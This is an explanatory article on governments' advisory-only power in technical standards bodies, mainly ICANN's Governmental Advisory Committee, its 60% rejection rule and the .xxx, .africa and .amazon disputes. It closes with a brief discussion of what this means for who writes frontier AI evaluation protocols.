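# Governments with Advisory-Only Power in Technical Standards Bodies, and What It Means for Frontier AI

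## Standards bodies and the positions governments hold in them

A standards body is an organisation that agrees on technical rules which others adopt, usually voluntarily. Governments vote in some of these bodies, but in others, including several that keep the internet running, they may speak while private parties decide. The best-known example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California that coordinates the internet's domain names. Governments advise it through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) but have no vote on its Board.

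In October 2026 the GAC met in Bali, with 67 members and eight observers taking part, and asked for earlier checks on people who register domain names. Registrars, the companies that sell names such as example.com, have 15 days after a sale to check the format of the owner's details and get the owner to confirm an email address or phone number. The name can already be working by then. Governments want registrars to finish the check before the name goes live, because in some fraud campaigns the malicious names are active only very briefly. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*, a German newsletter's account of the meeting, reports that the committee pointed to studies in which checks before activation were associated with less abuse. CADE's *ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee publishes Mumbai communiqué after ICANN85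 meeting* shows that governments were already pressing for faster checks in March 2026. The registrars said in Bali that they were willing to keep discussing the deadline, and the committee proposed doing so until the next ICANN meeting, in Lisbon in March 2027. The committee named two ways of making the change, a formal policy process or new contract terms, and governments have no vote in either.

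### What ICANN, IANA and the IETF do

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the name and gets back the numerical address of a machine. This works worldwide only if everyone relies on the same list of endings, such as .com and .uk. ICANN coordinates this list, called the root zone. It also adopts policy for generic endings like .com and .org (countries largely run their own) and applies it through contracts with the registries that operate the endings and the registrars that sell names under them. Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government, and the private sector must lead its policy process "while duly taking into account the public policy advice of governments".

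ICANN's Board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee chooses eight of them, ICANN's three policy-making groups choose two each, the organised community of individual users chooses one, and the president has the last seat. No official of a national government may be a director. The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) appoints a non-voting liaison, who can attend Board meetings, join the discussion and read the papers.

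Most policy starts lower down in ICANN. A rule about generic domain endings, like the one governments wanted in Bali, would normally go through the Generic Names Supporting Organization, whose council votes in two houses. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in one house, and commercial and non-commercial users hold twelve of the thirteen in the other. Where the contracts require a two-thirds council vote before ICANN can impose a new duty on registries and registrars, a proposal needs either two-thirds of both houses or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. Registrars could lose such a vote if they opposed a proposal alone, but they could block it together with the registries. The companies that would have to do the earlier checks therefore have a large say over the rule, while the governments that want it may send a non-voting liaison.

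Beneath the policy lies a good deal of record-keeping, known as the IANA functions after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The IETF's *Protocol registries (IANA)* sorts them into three groups:

- **Names.** The operator maintains the root zone, recording which organisation runs each ending.
- **Numbers.** It hands out large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on.
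- **Protocol parameters.** It keeps the tables of codes that software relies on. Port 80, for example, is the number for ordinary web traffic.

In an introductory booklet, IANA (2015) counted more than 2,800 tables of protocol codes and an average of 62 changes a month to the root zone during 2014. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, does this work today. Its job is clerical by design, and it doesn't decide what can be a domain name or choose who runs a domain ending. ICANN's supporting organisations set policy on names. A global policy on numbers can go forward only after all five regional communities agree on an identical text. The IETF sets the policy for protocol codes.

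The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols, the shared rules computers use to exchange data, including TLS, which encrypts most web traffic. According to its own introduction, the IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the more than 7,000 people who take part each year do so as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. Working groups decide by rough consensus instead of voting, which means that participants must address objections but need not all agree. The group's chairs judge when it has reached consensus, sometimes after asking the room to hum, and a steering group gives final approval. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) points out that the IETF has no national delegations and no seats for governments. Its standards are voluntary, and equipment makers and network operators adopt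 them because they want their products to work with everyone else's.

Private bodies ended up with this work partly because researchers were the first to do it. The US Department of Defense paid for the ARPANET, a research network that began operating in 1969, but an informal group of graduate students designed the protocol its computers used to communicate. Jon Postel alone did the record-keeping that later became the IANA functions. Governments' rival plan was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols that the International Organization for Standardization and the forerunner of the ITU's standards arm developed in the 1980s through committees of national delegations. The European Community, national telephone administrations and firms such as IBM endorsed OSI.

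OSI lost to TCP/IP, the IETF's protocols. Its committees set out to finish complete specifications before anyone had built a working version, and Bucknall and colleagues trace much of its complexity to the need to reconcile competing interests. The IETF asked for working software with each proposal, and TCP/IP already had a fast-growing base of users in universities. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were doing their own business by email over TCP/IP. American public money had paid for TCP/IP's development, so its success was not a victory of private enterprise over the state. But by the time the internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995, the people who understood the system and kept its records were outside government. Wikipedia's *Internet Assigned Numbers Authority* dates ICANN to 1998 and gives its main purpose as taking over that record-keeping, which Postel had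 run from a research institute.

### Advisory-only power and its neighbours

ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) has advisory-only power, which is a recognised right to be heard by a body, with no vote, veto or right of approval over its decisions. The body's rules must include this right, so that the body has to listen even when it would prefer not to. The ICANN Board must notify the committee's chair of proposals that raise public policy issues, the committee can raise matters of its own, and the Board must give reasons if it departs from the committee's advice. But the Bylaws leave advisory committees with "no legal authority to act for ICANN". Governments hold several other positions in and around technical bodies, and people often confuse them.

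Each member state has one vote at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Companies can join and do much of the drafting, but only states vote on the treaties. Delegates usually decide by consensus, though everyone negotiates knowing that a vote could be called. If checks on domain owners were a treaty question there, a majority of governments could approve them over the registrars' objections.

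A government with a **veto** can block a decision but cannot make one alone. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on common lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they will control, so any one of them can block a new entry.

**Supervision** puts a public agency above a private body instead of inside it. FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers, needs the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval for most changes to its rules. The US government had a more limited role of this kind over the root zone until the transfer of October 2016. ICANN sent each proposed change to a Commerce Department agency, which, as IANA explained, verified that ICANN had followed its procedures and then authorised the edit. A supervisor can reject a finished rule without having commented on it during drafting.

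Civil servants take part in the IETF as **ordinary expert participants**. An engineer from a ministry can propose text and object to other people's. The working group must address those objections as it would anyone else's, but it gives them no extra consideration because they come from a ministry.

**Lobbying** rests on no recognised right. According to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, Ukraine's representative on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) wrote to its chief executive, Göran Marby, on 28 February 2022, asking ICANN to block or suspend the top-level domains operated from within Russia. Marby refused. internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) quotes his reason, that globally agreed policies do not let ICANN disconnect a country's domains on its own. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*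 adds his statement that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority". Although the representative sat on the GAC, the letter was one government's request to an executive and not the committee's advice, so the Board's duty to give reasons did not apply.

Governments have little power beyond persuasion in some newer bodies. The Agentic AI Foundation, which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google founded in December 2025, oversees the Model Context Protocol, a common format that lets AI systems use outside tools. Bucknall and colleagues found that its eight top-tier members, all companies, each appoint one person to the governing board, and that the next tier shares one more seat. The charter reserves no seats for governments. Civil servants may contribute to the protocol like anyone else, but a government that disagreed with the board could only try to persuade it from outside.

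| Position | What the government can do | Difference from advisory-only power | Real body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Help make the decision | Its preference counts towards the result | ITU |
| Veto | Block a decision alone | The body cannot act against it | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| Supervision | Approve or refuse what a private body has decided | It has the last word | FINRA, under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
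| Ordinary expert participation | Argue on the same terms as everyone else | It has no special hearing as a government | IETF |
| Lobbying | Ask | Nobody has to listen | Governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation |

An adviser's role is harder to classify when the body can reject its advice only by a supermajority. ICANN has a mild version of this rule. When no government formally objects to a piece of GAC advice, the Board needs a 60% vote to reject it, which means ten of the sixteen directors rather than the nine needed for a bare majority. Governments have no veto, since ten directors can reject advice that every government supports, but they can block a rejection if at least seven directors side with them. The role still seems advisory at 60%. That description would be hard to defend if rejection had to be unanimous, because a single director could then protect the advice. The rule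 did not help the governments in Bali, whose communiqué contained no formal consensus advice.

The GAC also shares in making a few decisions. It is one of five groups in the Empowered Community, which can reject ICANN's budgets, remove directors and approve or refuse changes to the most important Bylaws. The Empowered Community (2026) certified its approval of one such set of changes in a July 2026 letter. The GAC cannot take part in the decision, however, when the dispute is about how the Board has carried out the GAC's own consensus advice. Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws* (2017) also reports a working proposal that the committee abstain from any final decision on which its members could not reach consensus. It is therefore safer to apply the term "advisory-only" to a kind of decision than to a whole body, since governments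 at ICANN advise on names policy but help decide some questions about how the company runs.

The other awkward case is an adviser who can also pass laws. Any government on the GAC could require the registrars within its reach to check owners' details before a name goes live. That would settle the matter for those registrars whatever ICANN decided, but it would not give the government a vote in ICANN, and registrars elsewhere could carry on as before. The Bylaws leave room for such laws by providing that, when the Board finally rejects consensus advice, its statement of reasons does not affect governments' own rights and obligations on public policy. Outside leverage is what a state can do beyond a body's own procedures, by legislating, buying, suing or taking the question to another forum. The definition of advisory-only power deliberately excludes it because a small state and a very large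 one hold the same seat on the GAC, so the seat alone cannot explain why they get different amounts of attention when they speak.

### The same question for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write, program and analyse data without a separate system for each task. To find out whether such a model is dangerous, testers follow an evaluation protocol, a written procedure that fixes the tasks, the conditions, the scoring and the result that counts as a concern. This is different from an internet protocol, which is a format for exchanging data. For example, to test whether a model can break into a computer network, somebody has to decide which networks to use, how many attempts the model gets, whether it may use hacking tools, and what success rate should cause alarm. A model that fails when given one attempt may succeed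 when given fifty, so the people who write the protocol partly decide which models look safe.

Governments have an interest in those choices because they answer for public safety. The United States has a testing and standards centre at its National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Britain has its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But the companies build the models and control access to them, government testing is largely voluntary, and in late 2026 a private standards authority for frontier AI was at the planning stage. A government could end up in the GAC's position in Bali, with a definite view about a technical check but no vote on it. It could also hold different positions in different bodies. Bucknall and colleagues note that the ITU has begun developing standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A state has a vote on that subject at the ITU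 but no reserved seat at the Agentic AI Foundation, whose protocol is already the most widely used.

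## Advice that must be answered: the rule for governments at ICANN

Under Article 12 of ICANN's Bylaws, the Board must respond whenever the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) gives it advice. Consensus advice, meaning advice to which no member government formally objects, is harder to refuse because the Board needs a larger vote to do so and must then negotiate with the committee.

### From advice to final decision

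The Board's obligations begin before governments have given any advice. It must notify the GAC's chair "in a timely manner" about a proposal going out for public comment, and it must take account of a timely reply before it acts. ICANN (2016) cited this provision in a scorecard, a table in which the Board answers the committee's requests one by one. The scorecard dealt with advice from a meeting in Helsinki, where governments had asked for a measured, sequential approach to releasing new domain endings. To clarify that request, it records that governments did not want to dictate a date for the next release and expected ICANN to propose a sensible timeline.

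The Bylaws require that GAC advice be "duly taken into account, both in the formulation and adoption of policies". They do not define "duly", and the phrase does not oblige the Board to agree. But because it covers formulation as well as adoption, the Board cannot properly wait until a policy is finished to consider governments' views. If the Board decides to act inconsistently with GAC advice, it must inform the GAC and "state the reasons why" it did not follow the advice. The GAC must also put its advice in a clear written statement with a rationale, so the Board can respond to its reasoning as well as its request.

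All of that applies even when governments are divided. The Bylaws add that the Board can reject consensus advice only "by a vote of no less than 60% of the Board". The Board and the governments must then look for "a mutually acceptable solution", promptly and in good faith. If they fail, the Board gives its reasons again in its final decision.

The vote to reject comes before the talks, which is a little odd. Ten directors could therefore vote against advice and later agree to most of it in the talks. The Bylaws do not require a second 60% vote after the talks, and they set no deadline for them.

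Suppose the GAC had advised by consensus in Bali that no new domain ending should open until registrars were required to check owners' details before a name goes live. If ten directors thought the advice premature, they could vote to reject it. The Board would then have to look for a compromise with governments, perhaps early checks only for customers who buy names in bulk. If the talks failed, the Board could let the new endings open anyway and put its reasons on the record. Registrars would have no new duty throughout, because GAC advice goes to the Board and cannot change a contract.

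This arrangement dates from 2016. ICANN's side-by-side comparison of the old and proposed wording, made during the drafting, shows that governments gave something up. Under the old text, the Board had to seek a mutually acceptable solution whenever it departed from GAC advice. *Annex 11* (2016), a recommendation by CCWG-Accountability, the community group that redesigned ICANN's accountability rules, kept that duty only for advice with full consensus. In return, such advice became harder to reject. The bargaining over the 60% figure was part of the process by which the United States gave up its role.

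### Ten votes out of sixteen

Sixty per cent of sixteen voting directors is 9.6, which is why rejection takes ten votes and any seven directors can prevent it.

The 60% needed for rejection is a share "of the Board", so a director who is absent, or who abstains because of a conflict of interest, has the same effect as one who votes against rejection. With four directors away, ten of the remaining twelve would have to vote to reject, and three could block it. If the 60% were a share of only the directors present, eight votes would be enough. ICANN's Board normally acts by a majority of the directors present, and nine directors make a quorum, so five votes can carry an ordinary resolution at a thinly attended meeting.

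If one seat is empty, the Board would need nine votes if "the Board" means the fifteen directors in office, since sixty per cent of fifteen is exactly nine, and ten if it means all sixteen seats. The clause itself does not specify which meaning applies.

When all sixteen directors attend, the higher threshold changes the result only if exactly nine want to reject the advice. Eight votes would fail under a simple majority too, and ten are enough under either rule. With twelve present, the threshold changes the result if seven, eight or nine want to reject. In 2014 ICANN consulted on requiring two-thirds of the Board, which would have meant eleven votes, one more than the present rule. CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (2014) contains the objection of DotConnectAfrica Trust, a bidder for .africa whose application governments had advised against.

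### How governments agree, and what one objection does

The Bylaws define full consensus as "general agreement in the absence of any formal objection". The GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025) use the same test, taken from United Nations practice, where adopting a text by consensus means adopting it without a vote. Advice can therefore have full consensus even if some governments dislike it or have no view on it, as long as none formally objects.

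Each member government has one accredited representative, who must hold an official position in its public administration. Governments cannot vote by proxy, and a decision stands even if some were absent. The committee needs a third of its current members present to make any decision. That is about 60 of roughly 180 members, so the 67 in Bali were not far above the minimum. A text can therefore have full consensus even though most of the world's governments were absent.

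The committee reaches agreement while drafting its communiqué, the statement it issues at the end of a meeting. The last step can be quick. In *GAC Communique Drafting (5 of 5)*, a transcript from the ICANN80 meeting in 2024, the chair, Nicolás Caballero, asked whether anybody was against a text, saw no raised hands in the room or in the online chat, and declared it adopted. The secretariat then asked whether another passage, on auctions between rival applicants for the same domain ending, was now redundant because governments had proposed formal advice on the subject. Governments had evidently been choosing how strongly to put the point while drafting.

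If a government formally objects, the committee can still write to the Board, but its chair must convey the full range of members' views. The Board must consider those views, but it does not need ten votes to act otherwise and does not have to negotiate afterwards.

There is a good reason to let one government's objection block consensus. Otherwise, a majority could put special pressure on the Board when other governments disagreed, and the directors of a private company would have to choose between them. Consensus advice also carries more weight as a statement of what governments want, because any of them could have blocked it.

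Governments that want ambitious advice are at a disadvantage, because a single reluctant member can ask for softer wording in return for not objecting, and the resulting text is often cautious. In June 2025 the GAC wanted action against criminals who register domain names in bulk. *Governments erect bulk-reg barrier to new gTLD next round* (Murphy, 2025) reported draft advice that the Board urge the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) to prepare "targeted and narrowly scoped" policy work. The Board could fully comply by sending the council a message, and it would be up to the council whether a rule followed.

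Each government can thus veto the GAC's strongest advice, though governments have no veto over the Board. A government can also influence the outcome by not using its veto. In 2013 the United States stayed neutral on .amazon, which let the other governments' objection go forward as consensus advice. A company that expects the GAC to oppose it needs only one friendly government willing to object to the advice.

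Governments cannot avoid this by changing their own rules. They can amend the Operating Principles by a simple majority of the members present, after a 60-day consultation, but the Bylaws prevail where the two differ, so advice that the GAC passed by majority vote would still get only the ordinary treatment. They could make a smaller change, because CCWG-Accountability left the committee free to decide how members raise objections, such as by barring a country from maintaining an objection that no other country will join. The 2025 edition of the Principles contains no such rule.

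### What a communiqué contains

Much of a communiqué is not advice. The GAC must state whether its advice is consensus advice, and that label determines how the Board treats it.

| Text in the communiqué | Agreement behind it | What the Board has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus advice | No government formally objects | Consider it, find ten votes to reject it, then negotiate and give final reasons |
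| Other advice | Governments may disagree, and the chair reports their views | Consider it and give reasons for acting otherwise |
| Issues of importance | Governments agree to raise a concern without making it advice | Nothing under the advice rule, though the Board comments in practice |
| Follow-up on earlier advice | Governments return to a request they have already made | Depends on the status of the earlier advice |

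Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* reports that in 2017, after the new rule took effect, governments were still discussing procedures for three possible types of advice.

The Board's handling of the March 2026 communiqué from Mumbai illustrates what happens to issues of importance. ICANN (2026) prepared written comments on each issue for an April call with the committee, and noted that the document "will not be presented to the Board for resolution". Directors do not vote on these issues, so the Board neither accepts nor rejects them and gives no formal statement of reasons. Governments may still make progress on them. In one entry, on urgent requests for the details of a domain's owner, the GAC welcomed the Board's agreement that registries and registrars should have 24 hours to respond once a request is authenticated, though the policy still had to be amended.

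The GAC met in Bali from 17 to 22 October 2026 and published its communiqué on the 26th. The communiqué contained no consensus advice, and by Domain Brief's account neither did the one from Seville in June. The GAC did, however, ask for new rules on abuse to be in force before any domain ending from the new round enters the domain name system. Under these rules, which the GNSO is writing, a registrar that finds one proven case of abuse must look into other domains that belong to the same customer or account, or that fit the same pattern. The GAC also suggested that registrars share information with one another, which it thought could contain abuse much faster.

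The request about timing has no special protection, so if the rules are late, the Board can let new endings open without a 60% vote or negotiations. Governments may have seen no need for formal advice because the GNSO was already working on the subject, which it was not doing when they drafted their advice in June 2025. They could turn the request into consensus advice in Lisbon in March 2027 if nobody objects.

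### Early Warnings and the 2026 round

A government that cannot persuade the others can act alone in one situation, when someone applies to run a new top-level domain, the part of a web address after the last dot. It can send the applicant an Early Warning, a notice that it sees a problem with the application and that a formal objection or GAC advice may follow. The applicant still has time to talk to the government, change the plan or withdraw. The notice needs no consensus because it is not advice from the committee, and it does not stop ICANN from evaluating the application.

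In the previous round, in 2012, governments issued 242 Early Warnings, more than half of them from Australia. Applicants' advisers still take them seriously. As the new round approached, Markmonitor, which manages domains for brand owners, included a long article on the 2012 warnings and advice in its *Q1 2026 New gTLD Report* (2026).

That new round is the first since the 2012 round, which produced more than 1,200 new endings. CircleID's *ICANN Reveals 1,615 Active Applications for 2026 New gTLD Round* reports 481 applicants. After ICANN published the list, each applicant had 14 days to switch to a different ending, for instance to avoid competing with a rival. Their choices became final on String Confirmation Day, which Domain Incite expected to fall in November 2026. According to Domain Incite, that day also starts a 104-day period in which objections can be filed and governments can issue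 Early Warnings. If the day falls in mid-November, the period will end around the beginning of March 2027.

ICANN (2026) opened the applications to public comment on 17 November, and its evaluators will consider comments that arrive by 16 March 2027. EconoTimes' *ICANN Sets March 16 Deadline for 2026 Domain Application Comments* (2026) reports that 1,606 applications were proceeding when comments opened, 705 of them competing with at least one other for the same or a similar domain ending. Applicants who withdrew by 27 November could recover 65% of their evaluation fee. Governments therefore had only ten days to read the list of 1,606 applications and alert an applicant before this refund lapsed.

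Other objectors must go to a dispute resolution provider, which costs the parties money, and rely on one of four grounds: confusion with another domain ending, legal rights, a limited form of the public interest, or harm to a community. Governments in the GAC can object on almost any ground they can explain. But Domain Incite judges that only the full consensus of the committee would have a chance of stopping an application outright. One government can therefore cause a company considerable worry on its own, but to have a chance of blocking the application it needs every other government at least to keep quiet.

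For some names, a government has much more power than this. Domain Brief notes that applicants for geographic names often need letters confirming that the relevant authority supports the application or does not object to it. Where the rules require such a letter, the authority can block the application by not writing one. This right of approval applies to one kind of decision and comes from the rules of the application round, not from Article 12. In Bali, the GAC asked ICANN and applicants to publish these letters where they are allowed to.

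### Is the 60% rule a veto under another name?

There is a reasonable case that the advice amounts to a veto. Most of a private company's directors might disagree with governments on a question and still be unable to refuse. Even after ten directors have agreed to refuse, they must keep talking to the governments. btw.media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* rejects both this description and the opposite view that the committee is powerless. It proposes looking at who can decide, what burdens refusal brings, and whether the public can see the bargaining between the advice and the final decision.

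The claim that governments hold a veto is weak on the question of who decides, because ten directors can still reject any advice governments agree on. btw.media describes the Bylaws as creating "deference, not obedience", and stresses that the Board keeps its own legal responsibility for the company. Even if fewer than ten directors vote to reject the advice, it does not take effect until someone changes a policy or a contract, and governments cannot do either.

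The GNSO council, which includes registries and registrars, also has this kind of protection. When it passes a policy recommendation by a supermajority, the Board must adopt the recommendation unless more than two-thirds of directors vote that it would harm ICANN or its community. That takes eleven votes, one more than it takes to reject governments' consensus advice. If the 60% rule gives governments a veto, the council has a slightly stronger one.

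The two rules can conflict. Suppose the council recommends a policy by supermajority and the GAC advises against it by consensus. If six directors or fewer side with governments, the other ten or more can reject the advice. If eleven or more side with governments, they can reject the policy. With seven to ten on the governments' side, the Board can reject neither the advice nor the policy, so governments and the council each block the other. Article 12 does not settle which rule takes precedence, and in practice everyone goes back to talking.

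The strongest argument that governments have a veto is that rejecting their advice is burdensome, mainly because it takes time. A company that has applied for a new ending has paid its fee and may have investors waiting. Under the 2012 application rules, consensus advice against an application created a "strong presumption" that the Board should not approve it. If the Board was still inclined to approve, it had to explain its reasons and negotiate first, and the applicant could run out of money or patience before the talks ended. The disputes over .xxx and .amazon each lasted years, although ICANN approved both endings despite governments' objections.

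The public can follow a fair amount of the bargaining. ICANN publishes the Board's scorecards and transcripts of the committee's drafting sessions, although the GAC's meetings are ordinarily private under its Operating Principles. The public can see less of what happens before a meeting, when an applicant or a registrar may approach individual governments and ask one to object.

Delay helps governments only when they are trying to stop something. An applicant for a new domain ending loses money every month that the ending is not on sale, so it has a reason to offer concessions. In the dispute over checking domain owners' details, governments want a change, and registrars can keep working under the 15-day rule until the talks end.

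## Did the advice change the outcome? Four ICANN disputes

Advice has influenced a decision if ICANN would have decided differently without it, including later or on other terms. Influence is hard to measure because no one can observe what ICANN would have done without the advice.

Counting how often the Board has rejected governments' advice doesn't show whether the advice changed outcomes, because advice can matter a lot or not at all without ever being rejected. Suppose that in Lisbon the GAC advises by consensus that registrars must check owners' details before a name goes live, and the Board accepts. Perhaps most directors already wanted earlier checks, and the advice changed nothing. Perhaps nine directors thought the advice was wrong but didn't call a vote because they needed ten votes to reject it, so the advice decided the outcome. Or registrars might have expected the advice and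 agreed to faster checks months earlier, leaving governments with little to ask for.

Rejections are no easier to interpret. The Board can vote against governments on the main question after ICANN has changed the details to suit them. Governments may also leave advice out of a communiqué if they expect the Board to reject it.

Individual disputes offer better evidence because they can show what the Board wanted before governments advised it and the reasons directors gave when they voted. In three of the four disputes below, a review panel faulted a refusal that governments had favoured, and ICANN had to decide again.

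### .xxx, 2004 to 2011

The company ICM Registry applied in March 2004 to run .xxx, a domain ending for pornography. It applied for a sponsored ending, which required an organisation to make policy on behalf of a defined community, and it named its community as the "responsible online adult-entertainment community". Independent evaluators found that the application did not meet the criteria. But only two of the ten applications in that round met all of them, and on 1 June 2005 the Board allowed ICM to start negotiating a contract.

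At a meeting in Wellington in March 2006, the GAC told the Board that several members were "emphatically opposed" to .xxx on public policy grounds. It also wanted any contract to contain enforceable promises on illegal and offensive content, the protection of vulnerable people, accurate records of who owned each site, and the protection of trademarks and sensitive names. A year later in Lisbon, it also worried that ICANN would end up overseeing what people put online. The Board refused the application on 30 March 2007.

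It is hard to tell how much the advice contributed to that refusal. ICANN's *Rationale for Approving Registry Agreement with ICM's for .XXX sTLD* (2011) lists the five reasons the Board gave in 2007, three of which cite the governments' concerns. Another was that ICM's community did not meet the criteria, a conclusion the evaluators had reached before the Wellington meeting. The Board might well have refused on that ground alone. InternetNews' *ICANN Again Nixes .xxx Domain* reported at the time that the debate around the vote had raised serious questions about government influence over ICANN.

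ICM became the first company to use independent review, ICANN's procedure for challenging the Board. Anyone materially affected by a Board decision can ask a panel of arbitrators whether it was consistent with ICANN's Articles of Incorporation and Bylaws. The panel does not judge whether a domain ending is a good idea. In February 2010, ICM's panel ruled two to one that the Board had already accepted ICM's community in June 2005, and that reopening the question was not consistent with neutral, objective and fair documented policy. All three arbitrators agreed that the ruling was only advisory, but the Board decided in June 2010 to follow it.

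In December 2010 the Board concluded that signing a contract with ICM would conflict with only three items of GAC advice, and it asked for the consultation that the Bylaws required. The GAC sent a letter on 16 March 2011, the two sides met on 17 March, and the Board approved .xxx on 18 March. ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) records that the Board and the GAC had not reached a mutually acceptable solution.

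The letter described the committee's views on .xxx without requesting that the Board refuse it. According to the text in GAC's *2011-03-18-ICM-1* (2011), there was "no active support" for .xxx in the committee, some members neither endorsed nor opposed it, and others were emphatically opposed. The committee's register marks this advice "Consensus met", presumably because all members agreed on how to describe their disagreement. ICANN argued that the committee had advised neither for nor against creating .xxx, so approving it did not contradict the advice on that point.

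Governments lost on the main question but got much of what they had asked for in Wellington. ICM's contract required it to verify the people who registered names and to keep their real identities on file even when they used a privacy service. It also provided for the rapid takedown of abusive names. The organisation making policy for .xxx would have a child protection advocate on its council, and governments could ask ICM to reserve words of cultural or religious significance. According to ICANN, many of the protections against abusive registrations did not exist at any other registry. Governments were not solely responsible for these terms, since members of the public had asked for some of the same things, but ICM did take their advice into account when it revised them.

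The directors' speeches are more direct evidence. In ICANN's *Transcript of Director Voting Statements for Resolutions 2011.03.18.23* (2011), the only reason Katim Touray gave for voting no was that approval would damage ICANN's relations with governments, many of which he thought would be "very happy to see ICANN gone". The governments' position clearly decided his vote. George Sadowsky also voted no, but he doubted that the industry supported .xxx and feared that countries would block it, so he might have opposed it whatever the committee had written. Among those who voted yes, Rita Rodin Johnston had voted against .xxx in 2007 but now felt bound by the panel's ruling, and Bertrand de La Chapelle expected that refusing .xxx would only bring a new application later, with fewer safeguards.

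The .XXX resolution passed by nine votes to three with four abstentions, according to eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011). That is 56% of the sixteen votes. The Board would now need 60%, or ten votes, to act against consensus advice, so the same vote would fall one short.

Governments might not have stopped .xxx even under today's rule, because the Board could have repeated its argument that the letter took no side and that approval did not contradict it. The Board would have had more trouble with the governments' concern about overseeing content, because on that point it gave reasons for not following the advice.

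Directors might also have behaved differently if they had needed a tenth vote. ICANN's transcript of the meeting shows that Sébastien Bachollet, who abstained, would have voted yes. He abstained because ICM had offered him a seat on the board of its sponsoring organisation, an offer he had not yet formally accepted and could presumably have turned down. *Why ICANN's CEO did not vote on .xxx* (Murphy, 2011) reports that the chief executive, Rod Beckstrom, abstained because of legal objections to the panel's ruling, not because of the merits of .xxx.

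Even a failed vote would not have ended the application. As de La Chapelle pointed out to his colleagues, it would only have meant that the Board had not yet decided to approve, and ICM would still have had a panel ruling in its favour. The higher threshold would most likely have led to another round of bargaining, with perhaps a few more concessions from ICM.

### .africa, 2012 to 2017

DotConnectAfrica Trust (DCA), a non-profit registered in Mauritius with operations in Nairobi, applied for .africa in March 2012. So did a South African company, ZA Central Registry (ZACR). The African Union Commission and at least a dozen African governments sent DCA Early Warnings. On 11 April 2013, in Beijing, the GAC advised by consensus that DCA's application should not proceed. The advice identified the application by number but contained no reasons. The Board committee in charge of new domain endings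 accepted the advice on 4 June.

DCA asked ICANN to reconsider, lost, and filed for independent review in October 2013. ICANN still signed a contract with ZACR on 24 March 2014. By DCA's account in the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015), ICANN had planned to sign on 26 March but signed early, the day after DCA asked it to wait. In May 2014 the panel ordered ICANN to stop work on .africa until the panel had ruled.

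In August 2014 the panel also disagreed with its predecessor in the .xxx case by deciding that its own rulings were binding. It reasoned that ICANN made every applicant give up the right to go to court, and that if review was only advisory, a company could spend a great deal of money on winning and ICANN could ignore the result. The panel called that possibility "a remedial scheme with no teeth". The Bylaws have described independent review as binding since 2016.

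DCA won on 9 July 2015. ICANN (2015), the minutes of the board's meeting on the ruling, summarised the panel's two main concerns: the GAC had given no rationale and ICANN had not asked for one, and ICANN had acted without checking how openly the GAC had arrived at its advice. The panel said it would have expected the Board "to, at a minimum, investigate the matter further" before rejecting DCA. *ICANN Accountability Deficits Revealed in .AFRICA Panel Ruling*, by NCUC, the group that represents non-commercial users at ICANN, noted that the panel had faulted the GAC as well as the Board. According to Domain Incite's *New gTLD program thrown into chaos as ICANN loses .africa case*, a former GAC chair had testified that the GAC sometimes used what the chair called "creative ambiguity", keeping its advice vague on purpose.

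ICANN thought it had followed its own rules. It pointed out that the guidebook for applicants did not require the Board to discuss consensus advice with the governments or ask how they had reached it. The Board's committee had also read DCA's reply before deciding. Thomas Schneider, who represented the GAC at the meeting, told directors that they could find the GAC's reasons in two years of earlier work, including the Early Warnings. The Board still resumed the evaluation of DCA's application on 16 July, with one abstention and no votes against. It maintained that this was consistent with the governments' advice because it had not yet decided whether DCA could have the ending.

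The resumed evaluation comes close to testing what the advice had achieved, because DCA's application was now judged under the ordinary rules. DCA lost again because it could not show support from at least 60% of Africa's national governments, which the rules required for a regional name. ICANN ended the application in early 2016, and ZACR opened .africa in 2017. The GAC's advice therefore probably did not change who got the name. African governments had more power through their letters of support. The advice did stop DCA's application earlier, but that gave DCA grounds for a case that delayed .africa, which many of the same governments wanted.

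### .amazon, 2012 to 2020

Amazon applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese versions. Brazil and Peru, which share the Amazon region, objected, and in July 2013 the GAC advised by consensus against all three applications. CircleID's *ICANN to reconsider the Amazon domain applications* (2017) dates the refusal to 14 May 2014, when ICANN published a resolution accepting the advice.

Amazon first asked ICANN to reconsider. This could do little for the company because, according to BTW Media, ICANN would consider only whether the Board had ignored material information or relied on false information. An independent review panel went further, ruling by two to one in July 2017 that ICANN had breached its own rules. Domain Mondo's *New gTLD .AMAZON IRP Final Declaration, What Happens Next?* (2017) reproduces a passage in which the majority objected to ICANN's "complete deference" to governments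 on whether the advice had a well-founded public policy reason. The panel also found that the GAC had treated Amazon unfairly by not letting it submit a written statement, as it had asked to do.

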